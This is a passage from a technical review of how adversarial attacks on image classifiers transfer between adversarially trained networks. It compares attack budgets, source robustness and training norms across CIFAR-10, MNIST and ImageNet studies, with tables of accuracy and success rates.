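| 0 | 9.4% → 13.4% | 30.0% → 53.8% | 18.6% → 52.2% |
| 1 | 9.6% → 24.0% | 38.2% → 60.4% | 35.0% → 82.6% |
| 5 | 7.8% → 16.0% | 22.2% → 53.4% | 15.6% → 60.0% |

At 8/255, the source trained at 5 did worse than the standard source on all three services. At 16/255, it did better on two and almost equally well on the third. The source trained at 1 did best at both attack budgets. A larger attack budget therefore removed the strongly robust source's disadvantage against the standard source, but not against the source trained at 1. This makes it more likely that attack budget contributed to the conflict between the results of Awad and colleagues, who attacked at 16/255, and those of Djilani and colleagues, who attacked at 4/255.

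### Ignored features or too small a budget?

Transfer may fall at large training budgets because the source does not use some features that the target uses. The attack would then change the visible content that both networks respond to but leave the target's other evidence for the original class intact. Alternatively, both networks might respond to the meaningful change, but the attack's perturbation budget might be too small to complete it. Both problems could occur in the same attack.

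Low similarity between the source's and target's gradients can't show why the target resists these perturbations. The target could depend on features that the source ignores. It could also respond to the same meaningful change as the source, but much more weakly per unit of perturbation than it responds to faint patterns. In that case, a larger meaningful change would still fool it.

At 4/255, the small budget is probably a large part of the problem. Perturbations of this size often fail even on the robust source used to build them, and the commercial results show that a larger budget can help a strongly robust source catch up with a standard one.

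The evidence at 16/255 points more towards standard networks ignoring the features that these perturbations change. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues, the perturbation's L2 norm could reach about 24, nearly five times the largest adversarial training budget of 5. A perturbation that large should often be enough to change the source's own prediction, yet strongly robust sources transferred less well to standard networks than slightly robust ones did. Entanglement between robust and non-robust features would limit standard networks' resistance, since a large visible change also disturbs some of the faint non-robust patterns.

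An experiment could separate the explanations by comparing sources at the same level of success instead of the same perturbation budget. Researchers could run targeted attacks on ResNet-50 sources trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 10. For each image, they would increase the perturbation until the source gave the target class a fixed probability, such as 90%, then record the probability that several standard networks gave that class. Targeted attacks suit this test because general damage to an image rarely makes a network predict one particular class out of a thousand.

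If the perturbation budget is the main problem, strongly robust sources should need larger perturbations than slightly robust ones, but should transfer at least as well once each source's own predictions have changed by the same amount. If ignored features are the main problem, standard networks should still favour the original class at that point, and the gap should widen as the source's training budget grows. Showing the same images to people would reveal whether a perturbed image can look like the new class to a person while a standard network still recognises the old one.

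The representation test needs a similar correction. Researchers could increase the perturbation until the starting image's representation matched the goal image's equally well in every source model, then measure similarity in the target model. If similarity still fell as the sources became more robust, weaker matching in those sources could not be the cause.

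## How well do attacks transfer between independently trained robust models?

Attacks built on one robust network fool another robust network far more often than attacks built on a standard network do, but less often than white-box attacks. When the attack budget is close to the training budget, attacks transferred between robust networks typically cause between a quarter and two-thirds of the accuracy drop caused by a white-box attack of the same size. With a much larger budget, they can remove most of the target's accuracy. These figures are for networks trained against the same type of perturbation.

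### Two robust copies of the same network

The simplest test is to train the same robust network twice from different random weights and attack one copy with perturbations built on the other. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with their wide network, limiting perturbations to 8 on the 0–255 scale in both training and attack. Seven-step PGD reduced the target's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2% when built on the other robust copy, to 86.0% when built on a standard copy, and to 50.0% when built on the target itself (the white-box attack). The 23.1-point drop from the robust copy was about 18 times the drop from the standard copy and 62% of the white-box drop.

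They also tested the simple network, whose layers are a tenth as wide, and pairs with one network of each size. The last column of the table shows the accuracy lost to the transfer attack divided by the accuracy lost to the white-box attack.

| Robust source → robust target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under white-box attack | Share of white-box loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
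| Simple → simple | 79.4% | 57.7% | 47.1% | 67% |
| Wide → simple | 79.4% | 65.2% | 47.1% | 44% |
| Simple → wide | 87.3% | 72.1% | 50.0% | 41% |
| Wide → wide | 87.3% | 64.2% | 50.0% | 62% |

Mądry and colleagues concluded that attacks transfer much less well between two robust networks than between two standard ones. In their experiment, an attack transferred between two standard networks of the same size reduced the target's accuracy to 6.6% for the simple network and 0% for the wide one.

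#### Do larger networks transfer less?

The paper also reports that increasing a network's capacity, or size, reduces transfer. Its evidence for robust networks is that the wide target was still 64.2% accurate when attacked from a wide source, while the simple target was 57.7% accurate when attacked from a simple source. But the wide network was also more accurate on clean images. Under attack, it lost slightly more accuracy than the simple network, 23.1 points compared with 21.7. As a share of clean accuracy, the losses were almost equal, at 26% and 27%.

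Attacks transferred best between networks of the same size, so similarity between source and target mattered more than the size of the source. Attacks from the wide source lowered the wide target's accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 15.2 for the simple source. On the simple target, the simple source lowered accuracy by 21.7 points and the wide source by 14.2. Mądry and colleagues had considered similar networks the likely worst case for transfer, so they mostly tested networks with the same basic architecture.

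The CIFAR-10 results for standard networks don't support the capacity claim either, since attacks transferred better within the wide pair than within the simple pair. On MNIST, doubling the number of filters in a standard network's layers made transferred attacks slightly less effective. Any effect of size on transfer between robust networks is small in these experiments, and its direction depends on how the researcher scores the attack.

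#### Searching harder on the source

A stronger white-box attack isn't necessarily a stronger transfer attack. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared seven-step PGD using the usual loss with 30-step PGD using a loss suggested by Carlini and Wagner. The 30-step attack was stronger as a white-box attack, leaving 46.8% accuracy instead of 50.0%. It was much weaker when both attacks were built on the robust copy, leaving 78.7% instead of 64.2%. One possible reason is that the Carlini–Wagner loss can level off soon after the source makes a mistake. The perturbation may then only just fool the source and fail on a network with a slightly different decision boundary.

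On MNIST, extra computation also strengthened the white-box attack much more than the transfer attack. Increasing PGD from 40 steps and one starting point to 100 steps and 20 starting points reduced the robust network's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3% under white-box attack, but only from 96.0% to 95.7% when the perturbations came from an independently trained robust copy. Most of the additional weaknesses that the longer search found in the copy were apparently specific to it.

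### Robust sources against modern ImageNet defences

On ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues tested robust source models on targets with different architectures and training recipes, using an attack budget of 4/255. They used the same robust WideResNet-101-2 whose attacks had transferred poorly to a standard ResNet-50, and compared it with a standard network of the same architecture.

The four targets were a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, the large ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L networks from Liu and colleagues, and an ensemble that combines a robust network with a standard one. The table gives each attack's success rate with standard source models and then with robust ones, counting every changed prediction as a success. The last row gives the white-box success rate.

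| Attack | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.98% → 12.44% | 0.60% → 9.67% | 0.51% → 8.94% | 2.00% → 7.59% |
| DI-FGSM | 1.51% → 13.83% | 0.92% → 9.74% | 0.88% → 8.72% | 2.79% → 7.07% |
| TI-FGSM | 2.04% → 12.39% | 1.19% → 7.28% | 1.22% → 6.78% | 2.08% → 5.09% |
| VMI-FGSM | 1.29% → 12.54% | 0.70% → 9.71% | 0.74% → 8.95% | 2.51% → 7.54% |
| VNI-FGSM | 1.35% → 12.34% | 0.80% → 9.46% | 0.74% → 8.89% | 2.45% → 7.57% |
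| Admix | 1.88% → 14.40% | 0.99% → 9.10% | 0.93% → 8.21% | 2.52% → 7.00% |
| UAP | 0.83% → 0.79% | 0.18% → 0.36% | 0.18% → 0.31% | 0.63% → 0.37% |
| Ghost | 1.13% → 14.15% | 0.48% → 9.23% | 0.53% → 8.16% | 1.70% → 6.69% |
| LGV | 2.17% → 2.78% | 1.05% → 1.60% | 1.10% → 1.57% | 2.57% → 4.90% |
| BASES (with queries) | 2.36% → 11.95% | 1.16% → 12.02% | 1.26% → 12.55% | 4.77% → 11.77% |
| TREMBA (with queries) | 4.06% → 10.58% | 1.47% → 4.94% | 1.25% → 4.40% | 2.94% → 5.33% |
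| AutoAttack (white-box) | 50.53% | 25.95% | 25.98% | 25.48% |

Robust sources raised the success rate by about 6.4 percentage points on average. (The paper gives 6.42 in one place and 6.49 in another, and its detailed results average 6.46.) Excluding LGV and UAP, which barely benefited, the average gain is about 7.8 points.

Switching to a robust source yields only a small gain in absolute terms because these robust targets resist even white-box attacks on most images. AutoAttack, which uses the target's weights, succeeded on about 26% of images against Swin-L. The switch raised Ghost's success rate from 2% to 31% of AutoAttack's, and BASES's from 5% to 48%, but no transfer attack tested on Swin-L reached half of AutoAttack's rate.

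The robust source fooled the standard ResNet-50 more often than any of these robust targets. With the momentum attack, MI-FGSM, it succeeded on 15.96% of images against the standard network, 12.44% against the robust ResNet-18 and 8.94% against Swin-L. However, a standard ResNet-50 is much easier to fool, and white-box attacks at this budget succeed on almost every image. As a share of white-box success, the source's transfer success was highest against Swin-L, at about 34%, followed by the ResNet-18 at 25% and the standard network at roughly 16%. This suggests that its perturbations suited the robust targets better, even though they fooled the standard network more often.

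#### Is the source's robustness responsible?

Comparing LGV with Ghost provides an informal control because both attacks start from the same robust WideResNet, but LGV's extra training destroys its robustness while Ghost preserves it. LGV succeeded on only 1.57% of images against Swin-L, close to its 1.10% from a standard source, while Ghost succeeded on 8.16%. Djilani and colleagues attribute LGV's small gain to the lost robustness. Architecture can't explain the gap between the two attacks, but other differences between them might.

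Blurring the source's gradient made attacks from a standard source more successful but made those from a robust source less successful. Against Swin-L, success rose from 0.88% (DI-FGSM) to 1.22% (TI-FGSM) with the standard source and fell from 8.72% to 6.78% with the robust one. The ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-L results followed the same pattern. A robust source's gradient probably contains less of the fine detail that doesn't affect robust targets, so blurring it removes more of what would have helped the attack.

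#### How independent are the networks?

The networks behind the BASES figures are less independent than those behind the Ghost figures. Ghost used only the WideResNet, which came from a different research group than Swin-L. The robust version of BASES also used Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L that Liu and colleagues trained with the same general recipe. BASES also queries the target, so its 12.55% doesn't measure transfer alone.

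The shared training recipe may have helped. BASES beat every pure transfer attack on ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L by at least two points, but it did worse than seven of them on the ResNet-18, which Salman and colleagues trained. An attacker who knows how a defender trained a network might therefore do better than the WideResNet results suggest. Testing BASES with and without Swin-B as a source would show how much Swin-B contributed.

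The two studies' results are also consistent with attacks transferring better when the source and target are more similar. On CIFAR-10, attacks from a source with the same architecture as the target did about two-thirds as much damage as a white-box attack, and attacks from a source of a different width did a little over 40% as much. The ImageNet source differed from all four targets in architecture, and its momentum attack reached 25% to 37% of the white-box success rate. The comparison between the studies is rough because the ImageNet white-box attack was AutoAttack, which is stronger than the seven-step PGD used on CIFAR-10 and so makes the ImageNet percentages lower.

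### Targeted attacks on robust networks

An untargeted attack can transfer by disrupting the second network in some general way, whereas a targeted attack has to push both networks towards the same wrong class. Springer and colleagues argue that successful targeted transfer therefore suggests that the two networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

The target networks were adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3, and the sources were ResNet-50s trained with a range of L2 budgets. The attack was the 300-step method described earlier, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Perturbations from the standard source did not transfer, but success rose substantially as the source's training budget increased. The results are plotted as curves, without exact success rates in the text.

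The most effective source model depends on how the target was trained. Against standard convolutional networks, targeted success peaked when the source was adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of about 0.1, and it had already fallen by a budget of 1. Against robust targets, more robust sources were more effective in this range.

Transfer was probably easier in this experiment because the attack budget was far larger than the targets' training budget. It probably also helped that Springer and colleagues took all their robust ImageNet networks from the collection that Salman and colleagues released, so source and target shared much of their training procedure. Neither feature explains why success rose with the source's training budget, because the attack budget and the collection were the same for every source.

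### Why did one study find much greater damage?

In Awad and colleagues' 2025 experiments, attacks from robust source models reduced the average accuracy of robust target models from 64.3% on clean images to 13.16%. Mądry and colleagues' wide robust network, however, kept 64.2% accuracy when attacked from a robust copy. These results seem to conflict on whether adversarial training protects a network from an attacker who trains a similar one.

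The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different ratios of attack budget to training budget. Mądry and colleagues attacked within the target's training budget, while Awad and colleagues attacked at 16/255, eight times their training budget. Adversarial training does not directly train a network to resist perturbations that large. This is an inference from two separate experiments, since neither study varied the ratio while keeping the source and target fixed.

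Comparing each transfer attack with its white-box equivalent narrows the gap. Awad and colleagues' robust sources had little resistance to white-box attacks even at 4/255. If the robust targets were similarly fragile, a white-box attack at 16/255 would have left them with almost no accuracy. The transfer attack removed about 80% of their clean accuracy, which would be roughly 80% of the damage a white-box attack could have done. For the two wide CIFAR-10 networks, the figure is 62%. Most of the apparent conflict may therefore come from differences in how vulnerable the targets were at the chosen budget, with a smaller part from differences in how well the perturbations transferred.

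Awad and colleagues' slightly robust networks also behaved more like standard ones. Attacks built on robust networks reduced the accuracy of robust targets about three times as much as attacks built on standard networks did, compared with about 18 times as much for Mądry and colleagues' wide network. This fits the earlier suggestion that a network trained at 2/255 keeps many of the weaknesses of standard networks.

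Other differences between the studies could contribute. One used CIFAR-10's ten classes and the other ImageNet's thousand, where a perturbation can push an image into many more classes that resemble the correct one. They also used different architectures, attack methods and forms of adversarial training.

Researchers could test the budget explanation by attacking one pair of robust networks at one, two, four and eight times the training budget. At each step they would record accuracy under transfer attacks from a robust source, transfer attacks from a standard source, and white-box attacks. If the ratio of attack budget to training budget is the main cause, accuracy under attack from the robust source should fall towards Awad and colleagues' figure as the attack budget grows. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from general damage to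 the image.

### Do robust networks learn the same features?

Attacks might transfer well between robust networks because adversarial training pushes the networks towards similar solutions. "If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All" (Jones, Springer, Kenyon and Moore, 2022) reports that "inter-architecture similarity increases with robustness". A robust ResNet and a robust network of another design should therefore classify images in more similar ways than standard versions of the two.

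*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) provides separate evidence and introduces STIR, a score that measures how much two networks share invariances. An invariance is a change to the image that leaves a network's internal representation almost the same.

The researchers trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG16 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10. They trained each architecture from two random seeds, with both standard and adversarial training, and compared the networks at the layer before the class scores. The ResNets shared many invariances when they had the same type of training, and fewer when one was standard and the other robust. With adversarial training, even networks with different architectures shared many invariances.

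Adversarial training also increased the similarity between networks trained on different data. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100 shared substantially more invariances at every layer when both were adversarially trained, so the similarity doesn't depend on learning the same classes.

A small robust network from Mądry and colleagues shows what such a shared solution can look like. They inspected two MNIST networks that had the same adversarial training but different starting weights. In the first layer, the robust networks used only three of the 32 available filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just rescales the image and sets everything below a threshold to zero:

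output = max(0, αx − β)

Here x is a pixel's value, and α and β are constants the network learned. With α equal to 1, any pixel darker than β − ε gives an output of zero before and after an attack of size ε, so attacking that pixel has no effect. Both networks also learned similar biases in their final layer, which made them less likely to predict some digits than others. Mądry and colleagues suggest that those digits are especially easy to attack. When they built these tricks into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

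#### How shared insensitivity helps an attacker

Shared invariances can help an attack transfer even if the two networks respond differently to everything else. Suppose two robust networks ignore the same 99% of the directions in a 150,528-dimensional image space. Their gradients then lie in the remaining space of about 1,500 dimensions. If they are otherwise unrelated, the typical cosine between them is about 0.03, compared with about 0.003 for two random directions in the full space.

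A standard source model lacks this advantage because its gradient includes many directions that the robust target ignores, so much of the perturbation has no effect. This is consistent with the lower STIR scores between standard and robust networks, and with the better gradient alignment that Djilani and colleagues measured between robust ones.

The example also shows why similarity doesn't guarantee transfer. A cosine of 0.03 is still small, and two networks that are insensitive to the same changes can give different weight to the changes they do respond to. STIR compares which changes the networks are insensitive to, while an attacker needs a change that affects both networks in the same harmful way.

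#### An apparent contradiction

Attacks transfer less well between robust networks than between standard ones, even if robust networks are more alike. Much of the difference could come from robust targets being harder to fool. By the earlier formulas, a transferred perturbation can fool a standard target but not a robust one, even when the gradients are equally well aligned.

Dividing the transfer rate by the white-box success rate doesn't fully correct for this. At a given budget, white-box and transfer attacks may both fool the standard target, while only white-box attacks fool the robust one. The standard pair then seems more similar than the robust pair, even if the models in each pair are equally similar. A fairer test would shrink the attack budget for the standard pair until white-box attacks fooled the same share of images as they do on the robust pair, and then compare the transfer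 rates.

Some direct evidence points the other way. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured the angles between two networks' gradients on the same images. The gradients of two standard networks were somewhat correlated. After adversarial training, the correlation was significantly weaker and transferred attacks were less effective. However, this training used single-step perturbations, which produced networks with misleading gradients on CIFAR-10, so the result may not apply to networks trained with PGD.

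These comparisons also differ in whether the two models share an architecture. Jones and colleagues' finding concerns different architectures, and so does the clearest increase in shared invariances. Two standard models with the same architecture may already be very similar, leaving adversarial training little room to make them more so. Adversarial training could therefore make models with different architectures more alike without doing the same for models that share one.

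### Undertrained sources

An attacker can also look for a better source among a network's checkpoints, the versions saved during training. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found that early checkpoints of standard networks make much better sources than the finished networks. They count a source as undertrained if it has had fewer training steps than the version with the lowest validation loss and has a higher loss, which makes it a worse classifier.

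Attacks transferred much better between standard CIFAR-10 networks when they were built on an intermediate checkpoint instead of a fully trained network. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a 0–1 scale (about 13 on the 0–255 scale), a momentum attack built on a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a separate ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.6%, while the same attack built on an intermediate checkpoint reduced it to 2.2%. For GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, the figures were 26.6% and 5.6%. Between two ResNet-18s, the best source checkpoints came from roughly epochs 20 to 40, whereas full training took more than 80 epochs. Gains on ImageNet were generally smaller, and some pairs with a MobileNetV2 source showed none.

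Intermediate checkpoints gave no such advantage for transfer between adversarially trained networks. Miller and Vosoughi tested this on ResNet-18s trained with a fast method that takes a single gradient step from a random starting point. The training and attack budgets were both 0.05.

They attribute the advantage of stopping early in standard networks partly to lower curvature, which leaves fewer local peaks in the source's loss where an attack can get stuck. Adversarial training already makes the loss smoother, as Zhang and colleagues found, so stopping early may offer little or no further benefit for robust sources. An early checkpoint may also still respond to patterns that a robust target ignores, which would make its perturbations less effective against that target. Measuring curvature and gradient alignment at each checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

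## What happens when the two robust models were trained against different perturbations?

Attacks probably transfer less well between robust networks trained against different kinds of perturbation than between those trained against the same kind, but few experiments test this directly. Most published experiments instead test whether a network trained against one kind of perturbation withstands a white-box attack of another kind.

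Suppose network A was trained against L-infinity perturbations and network B against L2 perturbations. A could be easy to fool with a white-box L2 attack and still resist attacks built on B. The white-box attack targets A's own weaknesses to L2 perturbations, while an attack built on B targets B's weaknesses and fools A only if A shares them.

### How the two budgets overlap on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a budget of 8/255 for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for L2 attacks. Some perturbations within each budget exceed the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is about 3.5 times the L2 budget. Conversely, an L2 perturbation of 0.5 can change a single colour value by half its full range, which is about 16 times the L-infinity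 budget.

The balls overlap. An attacker can change 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255, or all of them by about 2.3/255, without exceeding either limit.

L-infinity attacks usually fall outside the L2 ball because they push most colour values close to the limit. For a network trained at an L2 budget of 0.5, an attack at 8/255 can be 3.5 times as large, in L2 norm, as any perturbation it was trained on. If the attack succeeds, its size may be the reason, as it probably was in the experiments by Awad and colleagues.

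Attacks that share an L-infinity limit can also produce perturbations of different sizes. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, found that several attacks transfer better partly because their perturbations have L2 norms 70% to 130% larger. They recommend reporting both norms, which matters even more when the source and target models were trained with different norms.

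### Does robustness carry over to other perturbation types?

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested five types of white-box attack on ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Three limit the L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm of the perturbation. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so limiting it favours large changes to a few values. The other two are the JPEG attack, which changes the image's coefficients in the JPEG compression format, and the elastic attack, which shifts pixels to warp the picture.

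They trained networks at six or seven budgets for each type, then attacked every network with all 32 combinations of type and budget. The attacks were targeted, with a random wrong class for each image. The table gives their main comparisons.

| Training | More accurate against | Less accurate against |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, at budgets of 4 or more | Elastic attacks at budgets of 4 or more | L-infinity, L2, L1 and JPEG attacks |
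| L2 instead of L-infinity | L2, L1, JPEG and elastic attacks | L-infinity attacks, slightly |
| L-infinity, L2, L1 or JPEG instead of ordinary training | Weak elastic attacks, among others | – |

Robustness to elastic attacks carried over poorly, and strengthening it reduced robustness to all other attacks. Robustness from L2 training carried over better than robustness from L-infinity training. Kang and colleagues found this at all five pairs of budgets they compared, which ranged from 300 for L2 and 1 for L-infinity up to 4,800 and 16, on the 0–255 scale.

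The choice of budgets can still mislead. To show this, Kang and colleagues deliberately left out the smallest elastic budgets. In the remaining results, training against the other perturbation types seemed to give almost no protection from elastic attacks, but the full results show that it protects against weak ones.

#### A case where the two defences conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to one type of perturbation can rule out robustness to another. They used Tsipras and colleagues' problem, described earlier, in which a small L-infinity attack can reverse the average of the weak features but not the strong feature. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can hardly move that average, but it can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1.

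One theorem shows that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across an L-infinity attack with a budget of twice the weak features' mean and an L1 attack with a budget of 2. That is no better than always giving the same answer.

The proof compares two attacked inputs:

- An input labelled +1, after the L-infinity attack, has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
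- An input labelled −1, after the L1 attack, has exactly the same distribution of features.

The two inputs have different correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies against these two perturbations always add up to 100%, and better attacks can only lower that total.

The earlier example, with 100 weak features that each have a mean of 0.3 times the label, shows the effect on transfer. If training could produce only the two classifiers in that example, L-infinity training with a budget of 0.6 would produce the one that uses the strong feature, and L1 training with a budget of 2 would produce the one that averages the weak features. The table gives their accuracy, with the last column covering attacks built on the other classifier at either budget.

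| Classifier | No attack | White-box L-infinity, 0.6 | White-box L1, 2 | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature (L-infinity training) | 95% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Average of weak features (L1 training) | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.74% | 99.87% |

In this example, a white-box attack using the perturbation type a classifier was not trained against defeats it almost completely. Yet no attack transfers between the two classifiers, because the classifiers share no features. The conflict that makes both vulnerable also prevents transfer. A network's poor robustness to a new perturbation type is therefore not evidence that attacks will transfer to it from a network trained against that type.

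The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms, meaning norms Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is its own dual, so the result doesn't cover L2 and L-infinity, the pair most common in research on robust networks. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between robustness to L-infinity perturbations and robustness to small rotations and translations, although the limit on average accuracy is slightly above 50% in that case.

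#### The conflict on real images

Real networks show a weaker version of this conflict. Tramèr and Boneh trained some networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against a single type of perturbation, and others against whichever type was strongest for each image. They ran several attacks of each type on 1,000 test images and counted an image as correct only if every attack of that type failed. The perturbation limits on MNIST were 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. On CIFAR-10 they were 4/255 for L-infinity and 2,000/255, or about 7.8, for L1.

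| Dataset and training | L-infinity attacks | L1 attacks | L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| MNIST, L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| MNIST, L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, strongest of the three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | Not tested |
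| CIFAR-10, stronger of the two | 65.7% | 62.5% | Not tested |

On MNIST, training against L1 or L2 attacks largely protected against the other type, but neither gave useful protection against L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, the L1-trained network was three-quarters as robust to L-infinity attacks as the network trained against them. A network trained against both types was 61.1% accurate when the attacker could choose the more effective type for each image. The best possible accuracy would have been 66.2% if robustness to the two types did not conflict. Natural images therefore seem to have features that help against both types, unlike the simple problem in the theorem.

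PGD also overstates the L-infinity-trained MNIST network's robustness to L2 perturbations, which can make transfer experiments misleading. The network was 78.1% accurate under L2 PGD but only 14.0% accurate under an attack that uses the network's decisions instead of its gradients. The cause is the thresholding that Mądry and colleagues found in the first layer. An L2 attack can push a background pixel over the threshold, but the gradient is almost zero until the pixel crosses it, so PGD can't use the gradient to find which pixels to change.

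This is gradient masking that appears only outside the norm used in training. An L2 attack built on such a network could transfer badly because the network's gradients are uninformative, even if the target has the same weaknesses. For the same reason, L2 adversarial examples transferred from another network might fool it more often than white-box PGD does. Tramèr and Boneh don't report the same problem for their CIFAR-10 networks, whose L1 robustness was lowest under gradient-based attacks.

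#### Architecture and unseen attacks

Robustness to unseen attacks depends on more than the training norm. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack in three norms. They also changed the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. They replaced the usual stem, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a convolutional stem, which shrinks it gradually through several small filters.

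The table shows accuracy under attack. The first two networks were trained for 50 epochs with a basic recipe, and the last two were trained for 250 epochs with pretraining and heavy data augmentation.

| Network | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
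| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

Changing the stem of ConvNeXt-T barely affected L-infinity robustness but raised accuracy by 11 points under L2 attacks and 10 under L1 attacks. The larger networks rank differently in different norms. The L2 budget is fairly small, since an L-infinity perturbation of 4/255 can have an L2 norm of about 6. These figures therefore don't show that the networks resist L2 attacks better than L-infinity ones in general.

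Two networks with the same training norm and almost the same L-infinity robustness may therefore respond quite differently to other perturbations. A transfer experiment that changes both the architecture and the training norm can't separate their effects.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks on CIFAR-10 against a wider range of attacks, with nine types at 20 strengths each. Besides the three norms, the types included colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, and attacks limited by a measure of perceptual similarity. Each network's score was its accuracy as a percentage of that of a ResNet-18 trained directly against the same attack, so a score of 100 means the two were equally accurate.

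A network trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations had the best average score, 67.8. A network trained only against L2 perturbations with a budget of 0.5, using a million extra synthetic images, scored 65.4. No network scored above 3.3 on its worst attack. Spatial distortions were the hardest to resist, and the highest score against elastic attacks was 38.5. Dai and colleagues found that longer training against perceptual attacks raised the average score but lowered the score on the worst attack, mainly because of elastic attacks.

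The networks trained against Lp perturbations were thus fairly robust to many types of attack but seriously vulnerable to others, especially those that move pixels instead of changing their colour. This matches the earlier ImageNet results on elastic training.

### Direct tests of transfer

A direct test needs two robust networks, each trained against a different type of perturbation. An appendix of *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) includes one such test on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It used a "dual-perturbation" attack that makes small changes to the foreground and larger ones to the background.

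One network was trained against L2 PGD and another against dual perturbations. The dual-trained network typically resisted adversarial examples generated on the PGD-trained network and on a standard one. It resisted both PGD with an L2 budget of 2 and dual perturbations with budgets of 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background.

This result is weak evidence that different training prevents transfer. Both perturbation types use the L2 norm, and an L2 perturbation of 2 also fits within the dual budgets. If the target was trained with those budgets, its training already covered perturbations as large as the transferred ones. A harder test would use one network trained on L2 perturbations and another trained on L-infinity perturbations, because each would be tested on perturbations not included in its training.

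#### Sources with different training

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to resist transfer attacks built on publicly available models. They grouped these source models by whether their training was ordinary or aimed at robustness to L-infinity perturbations, L2 perturbations, or corruptions such as blur and noise. This grouping affected the defence more than architecture or data augmentation did.

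One experiment used one source from each group to train four networks, each on clean images and PGD perturbations from a single source. It then modeled a game in which an attacker chose the source and a defender chose the network. Average accuracy was 73.0% when both played optimally, so each network must have been at most 73% accurate against at least one source. Each network did well against the source it was trained on, so the source it did poorly against had different training.

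A single network trained on attacks from all four sources was between 90.4% and 96.3% accurate against each. The four sources produced different perturbations, but resisting one set did not prevent a network from resisting the others. This result is better for defenders than the conflict in the theorem.

The game doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using L2 rather than L-infinity sources, because much of it could come from the familiar gap between standard and robust sources. The training also differed from ordinary adversarial training because the defended networks learned from fixed perturbations made on other networks.

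Sitawarin and colleagues also attacked a conventional adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using 11 attack methods and 24 public source models, some of them L2-trained. The most effective combination of attack and source reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 68.8%, so no L2-trained source lowered it by more than 16.5 points. If the target was trained against L-infinity perturbations, as most such networks are, this is an upper bound on how well these L2-trained sources transfer to it. The result doesn't show whether sources trained against the same perturbations as the target transferred better.

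L2-trained sources can also work well on other defences. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) tested transfer attacks on a classifier defended by re-encoding the image. Of the individual sources, a network trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 gave the most effective attacks, but combining 23 sources and four attack types was much stronger than any single source. Because the target had no adversarial training, this doesn't test whether attacks transfer between two different kinds of robust network.

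#### The norm of the attack

An attack can use a different norm from the ones the two networks were trained against. Springer and colleagues built L-infinity attacks on L2-trained source networks, and the attacks transferred to L2-trained targets. Attacks can therefore transfer even when neither network was trained against their norm. Because both networks were trained with L2, the result doesn't show what happens when the training norms differ.

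### What to expect from an L2 and an L-infinity network

In terms of the earlier first-order formula, cross-type white-box tests measure the target's resistance but not how well its gradient aligns with the source's.

There are still reasons to expect some transfer between L2-trained and L-infinity-trained networks. Both kinds of training make networks insensitive to many faint patterns, which should help attacks transfer, as it does between networks trained with the same norm. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found, using several similarity measures, that networks' internal representations become more alike as robustness increases. If this also holds across training norms, it should help attacks transfer, although networks with similar representations can still make different predictions.

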